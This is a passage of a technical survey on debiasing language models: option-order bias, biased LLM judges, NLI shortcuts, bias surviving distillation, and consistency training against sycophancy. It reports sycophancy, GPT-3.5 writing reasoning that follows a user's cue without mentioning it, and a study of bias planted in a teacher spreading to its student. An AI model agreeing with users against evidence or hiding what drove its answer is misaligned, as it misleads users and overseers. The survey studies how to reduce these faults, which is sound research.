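The amount of data needed also depended on the task, with about 2,000 examples enough for coherence and 30,000 needed for RACE++. Running the teacher on all 24 orders of each RACE++ training example takes 720,000 runs. An error-correcting student uses 23 fewer runs of the large model per question than averaging does, so it takes about 31,000 questions to save as many runs as the training set required. For a model that returns only text, accuracy levelled off at 32 sampled answers per question.

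Every student was tested on the same kind of question it had trained on, so the experiments don't show whether a student would ignore the order of the options in a new task. This may not matter to a company that marks only one type of exam.

### Binding the letter to the answer

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary multiple-choice questions can leave it with a strong preference for certain letters. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU and got 54.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 65.7% when they moved every correct answer to A and fell to 45.6% when they moved them all to B. They suspect that part of the cause is the training data, in which some letters are correct more often than others, so the model learns to use the letter as a shortcut.

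They also think the model has a weak grasp of which letter goes with which text, so it may know the answer and still choose the wrong letter. Their method, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), trains the model to write the letter and the text of the answer together, with extra weight on the letter. It also makes negative examples by attaching the text of a wrong option to a random letter. For these, the loss is

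$$\max\big(0,\;\log\lambda-\ell\big)\quad\text{for correct pairs with the sign reversed, that is}\quad\max\big(0,\;\ell-\log\lambda\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the words in the example. The first expression is the loss for correct pairs. There $\lambda$ is 1, which gives the usual cross-entropy. The second is the loss for negative examples, where $\lambda$ is small, and it penalises the model until the mismatched pair becomes less likely than $\lambda$.

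Moving all the correct answers to one letter changed Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points before training on reordered options and 2.7 points after. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the average change fell only from 3.8 points to 3.0. Accuracy on the normal test rose by less than a point for both models.

Xue and colleagues also trained on every order of each question's answer options, using fewer questions to keep the total amount of training the same. This greatly reduced the bias too. They consider doing this for the full set of questions too computationally demanding. Adding one shuffled copy of each question took about as much computation as PIF and worked no better.

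### Rewarding the same answer in every order

Shuffled copies of a question put the right answer in different positions, but the usual training loss treats each copy as a separate question. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to connect the copies. Its method, PA-GRPO, modifies GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt.

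1. Put each question in several orders. Multiple-choice questions get five (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA), and comparisons of two texts get both possible orders.
2. Sample eight answers in each order, and convert each chosen letter back to the option it stood for.
3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. Add a consistency reward of 1 or −1, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. In multiple-choice questions, an answer gets 1 if it matches the most common choice across all 40 samples. In comparisons, the program pairs samples from the two orders and gives both 1 if they agree.
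5. Subtract the mean reward of the whole group, over all orders, and divide by its standard deviation.

The last step matters most for a model that always picks the first option. When it compares two texts, all eight of its answers are right in one order and all eight are wrong in the other. Plain GRPO compares rewards only within each order, where they are all the same, so the model learns nothing. PA-GRPO pools the 16 answers, so the correct ones score 1 and the wrong ones −1.

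The consistency reward favors the most common choice even when it is wrong. With $\lambda=1$, and ignoring length and format, a correct answer that disagrees with a wrong majority gets $1-1=0$ and the majority answer gets $-1+1=0$, so the reward doesn't favor the correct one. With $\lambda=2$, the wrong answer scores higher. Zheng and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$ after trying three values. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 increased consistency from 88.0% to 88.6% but lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 76.5%.

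The training data were comparisons from Chatbot Arena and questions from MMLU, limited to those on which Llama-3.1-8B had given inconsistent answers. The table shows that model's consistency in per cent. For the first four tests, which compare two texts, this is how often the verdict stays the same in both orders. For the other three, it is the average share of the 24 orders that produce the most common answer, so random guessing would score about 35. UniBias switches off parts of the finished model that favour certain labels.

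| Test | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, reasoning first | UniBias | PIF | Plain GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 68.2 | 59.4 | 84.6 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | 40.0 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 57.2 |
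| ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 84.2 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 77.9 | 81.9 |

Zheng and colleagues' main comparison is between PA-GRPO, which reasons before answering, and an untrained model that answers directly. This exaggerates the effect of training. On MT-Bench, reasoning alone accounts for 43 of the 63 points gained.

Much of the remaining improvement comes from plain GRPO, which is a form of data augmentation because it trains on the same reordered questions as PA-GRPO, with the same reward for correct answers. On PreferenceBench and ARC-Challenge, it achieves over 90% of PA-GRPO's improvement over the untrained model that reasons first. The share is 63% on MT-Bench but only about a tenth on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, plain GRPO reached 80.6% consistency. Adding only the consistency reward raised this to 83.1%, adding only the shared baseline raised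 it to 84.2%, and adding both raised it to 88.0%.

PIF did slightly better than PA-GRPO on JudgeBench but much worse on PreferenceBench. Methods applied to the finished model gave even less predictable results. UniBias and two others that Zheng and colleagues tried made JudgeBench verdicts less consistent than the untrained model's direct answers.

PA-GRPO also improved accuracy, though one of the largest reported gains looks wrong. On JudgeBench, the trained model judged 32.4% of the pairs correctly in both orders and 41.7% inconsistently. At most one of two inconsistent verdicts can be right, so accuracy should be at most 53.3% (32.4% plus half of 41.7%), but the paper reports 57.1%. Unless the researchers excluded unreadable answers, the gain over plain GRPO (48.2%) is at most about 5 points, not 9.

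The additions helped Qwen3-8B more on some tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its most common answer across the 24 option orders was right 56.7% of the time with the additions and 43.8% with plain GRPO. For Qwen3-32B, most differences from plain GRPO were only a point or two. A larger model has less bias to remove, so the additions may not help it much.

### Letters and positions

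Reordering options normally changes both the position and the letter of each answer text. Zheng and colleagues separated these two changes for the trained Llama model by either moving the letters while the texts stayed in place or moving the texts together with their letters.

On JudgeBench, verdicts were consistent for 79.0% of the pairs when only the letters moved and 45.5% when only the positions moved, so most of the remaining bias there is position bias. The difference was small on ARC-Challenge (95.6% for letters and 91.9% for positions). On PreferenceBench, consistency was 62.8% for letters and 66.9% for positions, both far below the 87.2% for ordinary reordering.

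That last result suggests the model partly learned to be consistent in one particular format. In training, the first option was always labeled A, but in these separate tests a question might list B before A. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge also dropped from 89.3% to about 81% in both tests. The untrained model might have struggled with the odd layout too, so a developer who expects unusual labels would do well to include them in training.

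### Training without the correct answers

It is also possible to reward consistency alone. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, measure how much the probability of each of the $n$ answers varies across orders:

$$B(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_\sigma\big[P(a_i\mid x,\sigma)\big].$$

In the two-option example, the correct answer's probability is 0.8 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.04. The wrong answer's probability has the same variance, so $B$ is 0.04.

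They fine-tune a model to reduce a logarithmic version of this measure. A model could reach zero by giving every option the same probability, so they add a penalty for spreading probability evenly. They train only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, on models with about 3 billion parameters. A run costs $6 to $9 and doesn't require the correct answers.

Averaged over three models and four datasets, the variance measure fell by 58%. The share of questions on which reversing the options changed the answer fell by 52%. Guda and colleagues also report that the training transfers well to other datasets, but their detailed results for Llama-3.2-3B contradict this. All figures in this table are percentages, and TeleQnA is a set of questions about telecommunications.

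| Test | Accuracy, untrained | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on TeleQnA | Answers changed, untrained | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on TeleQnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.8 | 53.4 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 54.2 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 37.0 | 32.1 | 33.8 | 81.3 | 21.2 | 90.1 |
| QASC (school science) | 48.9 | 95.1 | 13.7 | 65.4 | 12.6 | 99.5 |

Training on TeleQnA made this model less accurate on all three other datasets, and it changed its answers more often. According to the paper's summary, changed answers fell by 76% and accuracy rose by 28% in these transfer tests. But those averages match the results for models trained and tested on the same dataset, so they seem to come from the wrong rows.

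The variance measure fell in all of these transfer tests. On QASC it dropped from 0.0046 to 0.0012, even though reversing the options changed almost every answer and accuracy was close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. This can happen if the model gives all the options nearly the same probability, so that a tiny change is enough to change which one ranks highest. The penalty was meant to prevent this, but it seems not to have worked on unfamiliar questions.

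The other models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 89.5% to 30.1% on QASC after training on ARC-Challenge. Phi-2 transferred much better, reaching 92.7% on QASC after training on MedMCQA, although the paper gives two very different scores for the untrained model, 15.8% and 63.0%. I would not rely on this method outside the dataset used for training. It also gives up the main advantage of reordering, which is that the correct answer in one order is still correct in every other order.

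### Models used as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare the outputs of other models, and the order of the outputs can affect the verdict even when the judge is a large model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all about a tenth of the article's length. When a judge had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of the verdicts. This test needs no human ratings because at least one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong.

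The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. Three of the four judges switched their preferred slot when the layout changed. Correcting for a fixed slot preference could therefore increase the bias in a different layout, and a judge trained on reordered summaries in only one layout might not be reliable in the other.

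Letting the judge call a pair equal, and asking it to assess each criterion before deciding, reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% without any training. Disagreement here includes pairs that the judge called equal in only one order.

Chatbots are trained on scores from reward models, which have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, usually in favour of the first option in a list. Editing the models' internal representations often reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

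For judges that compare two responses, random ordering during training seems to help. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reordering the responses changed one existing model's score by 46.2 points on a test of instruction following. The paper's own judge, trained with the responses in random order, remained stable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 method that rewards a judge for being both correct and consistent across orders, so PA-GRPO was not the first to reward consistent verdicts.

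A statistical model can also remove the order effect after the judging. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume that the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ are

$$s_i-s_j\pm b,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the judge's underlying scores for the responses and $b$ is its preference for the first slot, added when $i$ comes first and subtracted when it comes second. For the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 in the earlier example, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, slightly different from the 0.60 that comes from averaging the probabilities. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, in both orders, to test their method.

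They point out that a judge without position bias can still disagree with people, so their method also uses a small number of human comparisons. Length is one possible reason for such disagreement, because a judge that always preferred the longer summary would choose the same one in either order. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of comparisons, excluding ties.

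## Whether debiasing survives distillation

A developer who has debiased a large model may want to distil it into a smaller student model that costs less to run. By learning to copy its teacher's predictions, the student sometimes inherits the correction, as did some of the students that Liusie and colleagues trained on permutation-averaged answers. The most detailed evidence concerns shortcuts, which researchers can expose with questions where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

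### Shortcuts in language inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found habits in how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They often added "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise, and a purpose or a cause to write something neutral. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI right, while always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. The best full model in the paper scored 87.6% on the MNLI examples that this classifier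 got right and 64.1% on the rest. Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue to the other two labels.

These clues also affect model-written data and newer models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in hypotheses written by language models, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that large language models keep 26 to 51% of their above-chance performance on MNLI when they see only the hypothesis.

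Another shortcut is word overlap. A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually entailed in MNLI, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs with this kind of overlap. Entailment is the right answer for half of them, so a model that always chooses it scores 50%. After ordinary training, the baseline in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS.

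### Softening the teacher's targets

One established remedy, product of experts, trains the main model together with a weak "biased model" that sees only the shortcut. If $p$ and $b$ are their predictions, the loss applies to $\text{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$. The main model gains little from learning an example that the biased model already solves, so it concentrates on the others. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, object that this wastes the easy examples and lowers accuracy on ordinary tests. They propose confidence regularization, which uses distillation instead:

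1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way and use it as the teacher.
2. Train a biased model on a known shortcut alone, such as overlap statistics or the hypothesis. Let $\beta$ be the probability it gives to the correct label of an example.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities for that example according to $\beta$.
4. Train a new BERT of the same size on the softened targets.

If the teacher gives label $j$ a probability of $t_j$, the student's target for that label is

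$$q_j=\frac{t_j^{1-\beta}}{\sum_m t_m^{1-\beta}}.$$

This gives each example its own temperature, $1/(1-\beta)$. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If it gives the correct label 0.10, they become 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. On an easy example, the student therefore still learns which label is right, but does not learn to be confident about it.

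The table gives accuracy in per cent. FEVER involves checking claims against evidence, and its symmetric version removes clues to the answer in the claims' wording. QQP involves deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS has the same task, but its pairs share nearly all their words, and most of them differ in meaning.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
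|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, treated for word overlap | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| HANS | 61.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| MNLI hard subset, treated for hypothesis clues | 76.8 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| FEVER | 85.8 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| FEVER, symmetric | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| QQP, duplicates | 88.4 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 | 19.8 |

On inference and fact-checking, confidence regularization improved the adversarial scores without lowering the ordinary ones. It also made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, cutting the calibration error on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4. It worked less well on question pairs, where the model still labeled about 80% of the non-duplicates in PAWS as duplicates. The biased model gave the correct answer a probability above 80% on 53% of QQP's training examples, compared with 12% of MNLI's, so many of QQP's softened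 targets were nearly uniform and gave the student little to learn from.

Copying an uncorrected teacher of the same size raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, so the softening did not produce all of the 8-point gain. Comparisons between papers are risky because ordinary BERT scored 61.1% on HANS here but 52.4% in *UNMASK* (2026), where product of experts reached 63.8%. Product of experts does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing it lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points.

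### When the student is smaller

Utama and colleagues' student model was as large as its teacher, so their results don't show what happens when distillation compresses a model. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with DistilBERT, a distilled version with half the layers. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3% on MNLI, but from 59.8% to 51.2% on HANS, which is close to chance.

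Du and colleagues partly blame the distillation process. I think model size is the more likely cause, because a six-layer model pretrained without any teacher scored 52.2% on HANS, and the first six layers of BERT scored 51.6%.

Their remedy softens the teacher's targets with nearly the same formula, but doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. They prune BERT to five different degrees and count an example as easy if its loss hardly changes from one pruned copy to another. These classifications matched Gururangan and colleagues' division into easy and hard examples 82.8% of the time. MiniLM, another distilled model, scored 51.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, 53.7% after learning from BERT's unsoftened targets, and 57.8% with the softened ones. Its MNLI accuracy also rose slightly, from 83.1% to 83.7%.

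Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student that matches its teacher's main score may still lose robustness, calibration or fairness between groups. Wang wants papers on distillation to state which of these properties matter for the intended use and which the student lost. Some losses would be welcome, since a teacher may have biases that nobody wants to preserve.

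### Students of debiased teachers

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, an October 2025 study by Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, tests teachers that had been debiased, unlike the one Du and colleagues used. It uses BERT and T5 for text, and ResNet and ViT for images, each in five sizes. The BERT models range from 2 to 24 layers.

The text tasks are MNLI and QQP, with HANS and PAWS as their respective adversarial tests. The image tasks are recognising blond hair in a dataset where hair colour correlates with gender, and telling land birds from water birds when the background may be misleading. For images, the adversarial score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds pictured against land.

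The study covers eight debiasing methods as well as ordinary training. Five are for text:

- product of experts with a biased model that sees only the hypothesis;
- product of experts with a two-layer BERT as the biased model, which needs no named shortcut;
- product of experts applied to attention weights;
- kernel whitening, which tries to separate shortcuts from other information in a sentence's representation;
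- curriculum debiasing.

Of the three debiasing methods for images, one retrains only the last layer, one samples examples according to their gradients, and one rescales the loss with a temperature. Cheng and colleagues ran every experiment three times.

They compared a debiased teacher with its smaller student, and then compared that student with a model of the same size that went through the same debiasing without a teacher. The second comparison is more useful to a developer, because a small model would probably do worse than a large one even if distillation did no harm.

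Students scored an average of 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary tests and 7.3 points below on adversarial ones. The study measures reliance on shortcuts by the gap between the two scores. That gap should have widened by 2.2 points, but the paper reports 12.7. This figure can't be right if all three averages cover the same models, because the gap would have widened by only 12.4 points even if the two scores had moved in opposite directions. The students seem to rely more on shortcuts than their teachers, but it is unclear how much more.

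Compared with no distillation, distillation changed ordinary scores by an average of 1.4 points, generally for the better, and adversarial scores by 0.7. Cheng and colleagues conclude that undistilled models are less biased because the gap between their ordinary and adversarial scores is smaller. But the gap also widens when a model gets better at ordinary questions and no worse at adversarial ones, which is not a good reason to avoid distillation. On the text tasks, distilled and undistilled models had adversarial scores within a point of each other, so distillation seems to have made little difference to robustness on those tasks.

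Distillation did worse on images. With the second-largest teacher, the smallest student scored 7.5 points lower on the worst group than an undistilled model of its size. When the student was as large as that teacher, the difference was 2.3 points. Teachers and students of similar size also gave the same answers more often. Both results fit the study's finding that debiasing transfers best between models of similar size.

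Larger teachers did not reliably produce better students. Relative to undistilled training, the smallest image student lost 3.3 points with a medium-sized teacher, 7.5 with the next size up and 1.9 with the largest. The paper's own example is a smallest-size student whose gap grew from 6.5 to 8.1 points when a larger teacher replaced a medium-sized one, but this example comes from ordinary training, so there was no debiasing to transfer.

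*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* states in its abstract that distillation undermines debiasing "overall". The abstract of an earlier version was more careful, stating that debiasing transfers effectively when teacher and student are similar in size, and that the effect depends on the method. The detailed results fit the earlier wording better.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that a bias planted in a teacher can also be stronger in its student.

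### What changes inside the student

Cheng and colleagues compared the internal representations of teachers and students layer by layer. The students' early, middle and late layers resembled the teachers' on ordinary examples, but the resemblance was weaker in the middle and late layers on adversarial examples. Distillation seems to teach a student to imitate its teacher mainly on the kind of text the student trains on, which would plausibly explain the loss of robustness.

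The paper also estimates how each component affects the output. Attention heads, which carry information between words, had a moderate positive effect in teachers and a negative one in students. The paper attributes this reversal to distillation but also reports negative effects for attention heads in models trained without a teacher, so the reversal may have another cause, such as the students' smaller size.

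Confidence may matter more. Distilled models made more confident predictions than undistilled ones, and confidence regularization is designed to prevent overconfidence on easy examples. The study didn't include that method, so it is unclear whether softened targets would help debiasing survive distillation.

### Three remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the loss. They trained both teacher and student on better data, using filtered synthetic examples for text and equal groups for images. They distilled in steps, using each student as the teacher for the next smaller one. They also initialized the student with its teacher's weights, using the first few layers if the teacher was larger. The table gives the average differences in points, so smaller numbers are better.

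| Distillation | Teacher and student, ordinary tests | Teacher and student, adversarial tests | Teacher and student, reported gap | Undistilled and distilled, reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| In steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |

Better data helped most, but it recovered only 1.9 of the 7.3 points lost on adversarial tests. Distilling in steps recovered 1.4 points, and starting from the teacher's weights recovered 0.8. The paper's conclusion calls all three improvements significant, although its results section describes the gains from starting with the teacher's weights as non-significant.

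These figures are differences between the teacher's and the student's scores, and the better data changed the teacher as well. A difference could therefore shrink because the student improved or because the teacher got worse, and the averages don't show which happened. FairDistillation deliberately avoided starting the student from the teacher's weights, but doing so makes more sense if the teacher has been debiased.

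### Why DistilBERT amplifies gender bias

Social bias can grow during distillation even when nobody has tried to debias the teacher. Gupta and colleagues found this in GPT-2, and earlier work had found it in DistilBERT. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by retraining DistilBERT on 30% of its original text. They measured bias with six SEAT tests, which check how strongly a model associates male and female names or pronouns with careers and family, maths and arts, or science and arts.

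Students with fewer layers had higher bias scores, with a correlation of −0.82 between layer count and bias. The training loss also affected bias. DistilBERT is trained to match its teacher's output probabilities, predict hidden words, and align its internal representations with the teacher's. Training it without the output-matching objective lowered the average SEAT bias score from 0.992 to 0.670 and the average on GLUE's language-understanding tasks from 76.7 to 75.2.

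The reported average of 0.670 looks like an error, since the six scores average 0.697. The average fell from 1.34 to 0.63 on the three tests with names but rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on the three with pronouns. The teacher's probabilities therefore seem to pass on associations with names, but this experiment doesn't show the same for pronouns. Ahn and colleagues also don't report BERT's own scores, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the bias was already in BERT.

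Their remedy blends gendered words with their counterparts during distillation. When a word such as "he" appears, the program draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\bar x=\lambda x_{\text{he}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{she}},\qquad \bar y=\lambda y_{\text{he}}+(1-\lambda)y_{\text{she}},$$

where $x$ is the student's input vector for the word and $y$ is the teacher's output scores. The student then learns to produce $\bar y$ from $\bar x$. Gupta and colleagues' ERA also combines the teacher's predictions for two genders, but it leaves the student's input as ordinary text.

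Blending lowered the average SEAT score from 0.992 to 0.738 and left the GLUE average at 76.7. Learning from a teacher already debiased with an existing method gave a SEAT average of 0.836. Blending helped mostly on the pronoun tests, where the average fell from 0.65 to 0.27. On the name tests it fell only from 1.34 to 1.20, perhaps because John and Mary were the only names among the ten blended word pairs. Blending the teacher's output representations instead raised the overall score slightly, which Ahn and colleagues could not explain.

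*DiFair* (2023) also tested DistilBERT, checking whether it is neutral about gender where it should be and still predicts the right gender where the sentence determines it. Distillation appeared to improve neutrality, but it reduced the score on sentences with a determined gender by more than 25%. The paper suggests that distilled models may simply be worse at predicting words, so the probabilities of male and female words are both low and therefore similar.

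Removing the bias by editing one part of the model would also be hard. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, could not trace gender bias to any particular layer, and found that it was more evenly spread across the attention heads in DistilBERT than in BERT.

### Repairing a student afterwards

Many developers use distilled models that others trained, without access to the training data. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct such models. The method needs pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt, and some general text to stand in for the missing training data. In one pair, about the origin of fortune cookies, the good answer is San Francisco and the bad answer is China.

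The repair looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Psi_x(\theta)+\eta\,\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

Here $D$ is the general text, $\theta_0$ is the distilled model's original weights, and $\Psi_x$ measures how far the predictions on text $x$ have moved from the original ones. $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ falls as the model comes to favour the good answers, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. Shubham and colleagues approximate the solution with a single step:

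$$\theta\approx\theta_0-\eta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\theta_0).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $G$, computed from 10,000 samples, estimates how strongly each change to the weights would affect predictions on the general text. The step is therefore small in directions that would disturb what the model already does well.

They repaired three GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters, distilled from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and three Qwen students with 200 million to 1.2 billion, distilled from a 1.8-billion-parameter one. The log-odds measure improved by 5.3 to 8.6% for everyday ethics and by 1.6 to 6.1% for truthfulness. Perplexity rose by at most 1.56%, and sometimes fell. (The abstract promises a rise of less than 1%.)

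An 8% change in log-odds does not mean 8% more good answers. For the largest GPT-2 student, the truthfulness measure fell from 6.29 to 5.99, where lower is better. If the measure compares the odds of the false answer with those of the true one, as its direction suggests, the repaired model still gave the false answers much higher probability. The results don't show how much of the problem came from distillation, because they include no scores for the teachers. They also don't compare the repair with any other method.

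The method could in principle reduce social bias, given suitable pairs of answers, but Shubham and colleagues tested it only on truthfulness and ethics. They leave other kinds of trustworthiness, larger models and open-ended text to future work.

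## Training a model to repeat its answer to a prompt without the cue

A chatbot that answers a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. The added sentence is a cue, text that points to one answer without giving evidence for it. In consistency training, a developer removes the cue, records the model's answer, and trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. Unlike ERA and training on reordered options, this method doesn't require averaging or editing the model's predictions, because the model without the cue serves as the debiased teacher.

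### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that later work builds on, known as BCT:

1. Ask the model a question with no cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that points to an option chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response to the prompt with the cue.

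One example question is about oil spills and plants. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 wrote that spills usually reduce the nutrients available, which supports option A. When a cue in the prompt favoured B, the model wrote that oil can break down and increase the nutrients overall, without mentioning the cue. The training example pairs the prompt that favours B with the reasoning written without the cue, which supports A.

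Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the prompt with the cue, $P_0$ the original model and $P_\theta$ the model in training. The saved response $y$ is a sample from $P_0(\cdot\mid x)$, so the average loss is

$$\mathbb E_y\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x')\big]=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)+\text{constant}.$$

Training a model this way is distillation from sampled answers, as in Liusie and colleagues' method for models that return only text. The loss is lowest when the model responds to the cued prompt exactly as it responded to the clean one before training. The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so the method works on unlabeled questions. For the same reason, a model that fully minimizes the loss ignores every cue, including cues that point to the correct answer.

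Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with direct answers. The cue was always a user suggesting an answer, but they used 64 paraphrases and varied its place in the prompt. They also included 10,000 ordinary instructions paired with the model's own responses. For comparison, they trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without cues.

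The models were tested on questions from other datasets, with cues pointing to wrong answers. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the wrong option when the cue pointed to it. For two cues, the question "Are you sure?" and the order of two responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
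| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong earlier answer attributed to the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marked correct answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet, when judging whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
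| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the untrained cues by 37% on average. About a third of each reduction also appeared in the control, so part of it came simply from training the model on its own answers. When training used a single phrasing of the cue instead of varied wording, the average reduction on untrained cues was only 20%.

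BCT did little to stop a written argument in the prompt from swaying the model, perhaps because the model copied the argument's flawed steps. It reduced bias from the order of two responses no more than the control did. Two responses always appear in some order, so the model has no prompt without the cue to learn from. BCT also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers paraphrased the question.

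The model's biased reasoning was sometimes coherent enough to persuade a reader. The researchers judged this to be true of 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to one set of questions, compared with 21.9% for the control and 15.1% after BCT. This is a good reason not to rely on human raters, who might reward such responses.

Accuracy without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as in the control. But on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model may have learned to disregard some things it should have followed.

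### Matching outputs or activations

A model can also learn to process the two prompts in the same way internally. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call this activation consistency training (ACT). If $h_{l,t}(x)$ is the model's internal state at layer $l$ and word position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{l,t}\Big[\big\|h^{\theta}_{l,t}(x')-h^{0}_{l,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

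where $\theta$ marks the model in training and 0 the original. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable.

An initial test of the idea, without training, copied the model's internal states from a run on the clean prompt into a run on the cued prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

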